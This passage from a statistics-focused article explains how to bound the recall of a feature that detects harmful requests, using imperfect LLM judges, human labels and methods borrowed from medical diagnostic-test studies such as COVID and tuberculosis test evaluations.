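To show with 95% confidence that the "all" rule has a specificity of at least 99.95%, people would have to label about 6,000 harmless texts, and the rule would have to flag none of them. That is more than the roughly 5,500 labels needed to estimate recall directly to within 10 points. The limits therefore save work only if the researcher can use the same minimums many times, for instance on each month's traffic.

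*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* includes an example with a common concept, toxicity. Three models from 2023 (GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2) judged 1,000 responses, 65% of which experts considered toxic. The minimums came from the experts' labels on the 650 toxic and 350 other responses, with an allowance for sampling error. The resulting limits on prevalence were 47% and 74%. The 1,000 expert labels alone would give about 62% to 68% if the responses were a random sample. For a rare concept, 350 harmless texts would also be far too few. Even if the "all" rule flagged none of them, its false-positive rate could be as high as 0.85%, more than the 0.82% of texts it flags in the invented corpus, so there would be no lower limit on prevalence.

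Having people check the flagged texts requires far fewer labels. If at least a share ρ of the texts in some group contain the concept, prevalence is at least ρ times the group's share of the corpus. Suppose people read 200 of the 8,199 texts that both judges flag and find the concept in 198. Then, with 95% confidence, at least 96.9% of the group contains the concept and recall is at most about 76%. This upper limit is slightly tighter than the 78% in the table and requires a thirtieth of the labels.

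No such shortcut exists for the lower limit on recall, which depends on the minimum sensitivity. If the "all" rule really finds 81% of harmful requests, showing that it finds at least 75% would take about 150 of them. These must be typical of all harmful requests, including those that no detector finds. In the example with easy and hard requests, the "all" rule finds every easy request but only 54.5% of all harmful requests. A researcher who tested it on easy ones would consider 75% a cautious minimum and calculate limits on recall of 81% and 100%, when the true recall is 60%. The formula doesn't assume independence, but its limits are reliable only if the minimums are correct.

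### Limits from the feature's own agreement with a judge

Another method uses how often the feature and the reference agree, without measuring the feature's precision. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (Obradović, 2022) derives the narrowest possible limits when the researcher knows the reference's sensitivity and specificity but assumes nothing about shared errors.

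In the invented corpus, the "all" rule finds 8,100 of the 10,000 harmful requests and wrongly flags 99 other texts. The feature fires on 4,860 of the texts the rule flags. At most 99 of these are false positives, so between 4,761 and 4,860 are harmful requests. The feature also fires on 2,640 texts that the rule doesn't flag. These could include anywhere from none to all of the 1,900 harmful requests that the rule misses. Recall is therefore between 4,761 and 6,760 out of 10,000, or 48% to 68%.

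Obradović applied this method to BinaxNOW, a rapid antigen test for COVID-19. In the study behind its emergency authorisation, the test missed 15.4% of the infections that a laboratory PCR test detected. PCR also misses some infections, mainly when there is no virus on the swab. Assuming that PCR detects 90% of infections and has no false positives, Obradović estimated that the rapid test missed between 20% and 23.9% of all infections.

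If the two tests had erred independently, the rapid test's true miss rate would have been 15.4%, the same as among the infections that PCR detected, but that is outside the limits. If PCR's sensitivity is 90%, the data are evidence that the tests tended to miss the same infections, though the estimates also carry sampling error. Too few people with negative PCR results tested positive on the rapid test for it to have detected most of the infections that PCR missed. A feature and a judge could also tend to miss the same cases, and the limits would sometimes show this.

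Adding an assumption can narrow the interval, but a false assumption can make it exclude the true recall. Obradović considers assuming that the new test is more likely than not to miss an infection that the reference misses, which is plausible when both tests use the same kind of swab. The same assumption sounds plausible for a feature and LLM judges. In the invented corpus, it would mean that the feature fires on at most 950 of the 1,900 harmful requests that the "all" rule misses, which would lower the upper limit on recall from 68% to 58%. The feature actually fires on 1,140 of them, so the true recall of 60% falls outside the narrower interval.

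### What to report

Medical researchers have a checklist for studies of this kind, STARD-BLCM, which adapts the usual standards for reporting diagnostic accuracy to Bayesian latent class models. Kostoulas, Nielsen and colleagues (2017) summarise the main additions in *Reporting guidelines for diagnostic accuracy studies that use Bayesian latent class models*. A study should define the target condition explicitly, describe the model and its assumptions in detail, and justify its priors. A similar report for a feature might contain the following.

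| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Target | A request that at least two of three trained readers judge harmful under written guidelines |
| Corpus | 1,000,000 conversations drawn at random from one month's traffic |
| Threshold | Activation above zero on any token of the conversation |
| Detectors | The feature, and one LLM judge with its version and full prompt |
| Sampling | Random labels for 500 of 7,500 firing texts, 1,000 of 13,485 silent texts that the judge flagged, and 1,000 of 979,015 texts that neither flagged |
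| Labels found | 400, 267 and 0 texts with the concept |
| Main assumption | The readers' verdicts are correct under the guidelines |
| Recall | 48% to 63%, or 60% if the judge finds the feature's misses as often as its hits |

*Evaluation of the sensitivity and specificity of three diagnostic tests*, a study of Q fever bacteria in Indian cattle and buffaloes that followed the checklist, states its target. It counts an animal as infected if the bacterium ever persisted long enough to cause a detectable immune response. Two of the three tests look for the bacterium's DNA, so if they correctly found no bacteria in an animal that recovered years ago, they would be counted as missing an infection. Readers can work this out only because the study states its definition.

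A report should also describe the mix of easy and hard texts. In *21a. Participants with the target condition*, the EQUATOR Network asks medical researchers to report how severe their patients' disease was, because a test's measured accuracy can vary with severity (spectrum bias). For harmful requests, a report could give the number of blunt and indirect requests among the confirmed examples, and the feature's recall on each type.

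The range in the example comes from two calculations. Based on the labels, there are an estimated 6,000 hits and about 3,600 misses that the judge flagged, so recall can't be above about 63%. A sample of 1,000 texts that neither detector flagged contained no harmful requests, but at the 95% level there could still be about 2,900 more misses among all such texts, which would put recall at 48%. Sampling error in the other two groups would widen the range by two or three points at each end.

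Where recall lies within this range depends on how often the judge flags the requests that the feature misses. The labels show that the judge flags 90% of the feature's hits, but its rate on the misses is unknown.

| Share of the feature's misses that the judge flags | Total misses | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3,600 | 63% |
| 90%, the same as for hits | 4,000 | 60% |
| 75% | 4,800 | 56% |
| 60% | 6,000 | 50% |
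| 45% | 8,000 | 43% |

The last row is implausible given the labels. If it were true, 1,000 random texts that neither detector flagged would contain four or five harmful requests on average, and the chance of finding none would be only 1%. Without those 1,000 labels, the researcher could not rule it out. For panels of judges, Ameur and colleagues likewise take any limit on shared errors from human labels, separate experiments or a range chosen in advance. If none of these is available, they recommend reporting the estimate under independence with a curve that shows how it changes.

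Latent class studies can report results from several models. *Community-acquired pneumonia identification from electronic health records* used four algorithms to identify pneumonia in patients' records. It first fitted a model in which the algorithms err independently, then others that allow particular pairs to share errors, such as the algorithms based on diagnostic codes and X-ray reports. A researcher using several judges to estimate a feature's recall should choose which pairs may share errors before seeing the results, and publish the recall from every model, including any that fit badly.

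The priors should appear next to the estimates, because they can affect recall more than other figures. Gomez-Buendia, Pozo and colleagues (2023) reviewed 25 studies that used Bayesian latent class models in *Accuracy of Tests for Diagnosis of Animal Tuberculosis*. Where the studies had informative priors, they measured the overlap between the prior and posterior distributions. The median overlap was 61% for sensitivity (recall) and 30% for specificity, so the data had changed the distributions for sensitivity much less. Seven of the 25 studies didn't check how their results depended on the priors.

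Only three of the 25 explained how they had chosen their sample size. This matters for recall because a researcher who keeps labelling until the interval looks good will publish intervals that are too narrow. Ameur and colleagues simulated checking an ordinary 95% interval after every task, up to 3,000 tasks. The interval contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of the runs. A method designed for repeated checking did so in 99.5% of the runs, but its intervals were wider. Researchers should therefore either fix the number of labels in advance or use such a method, and report which they did.
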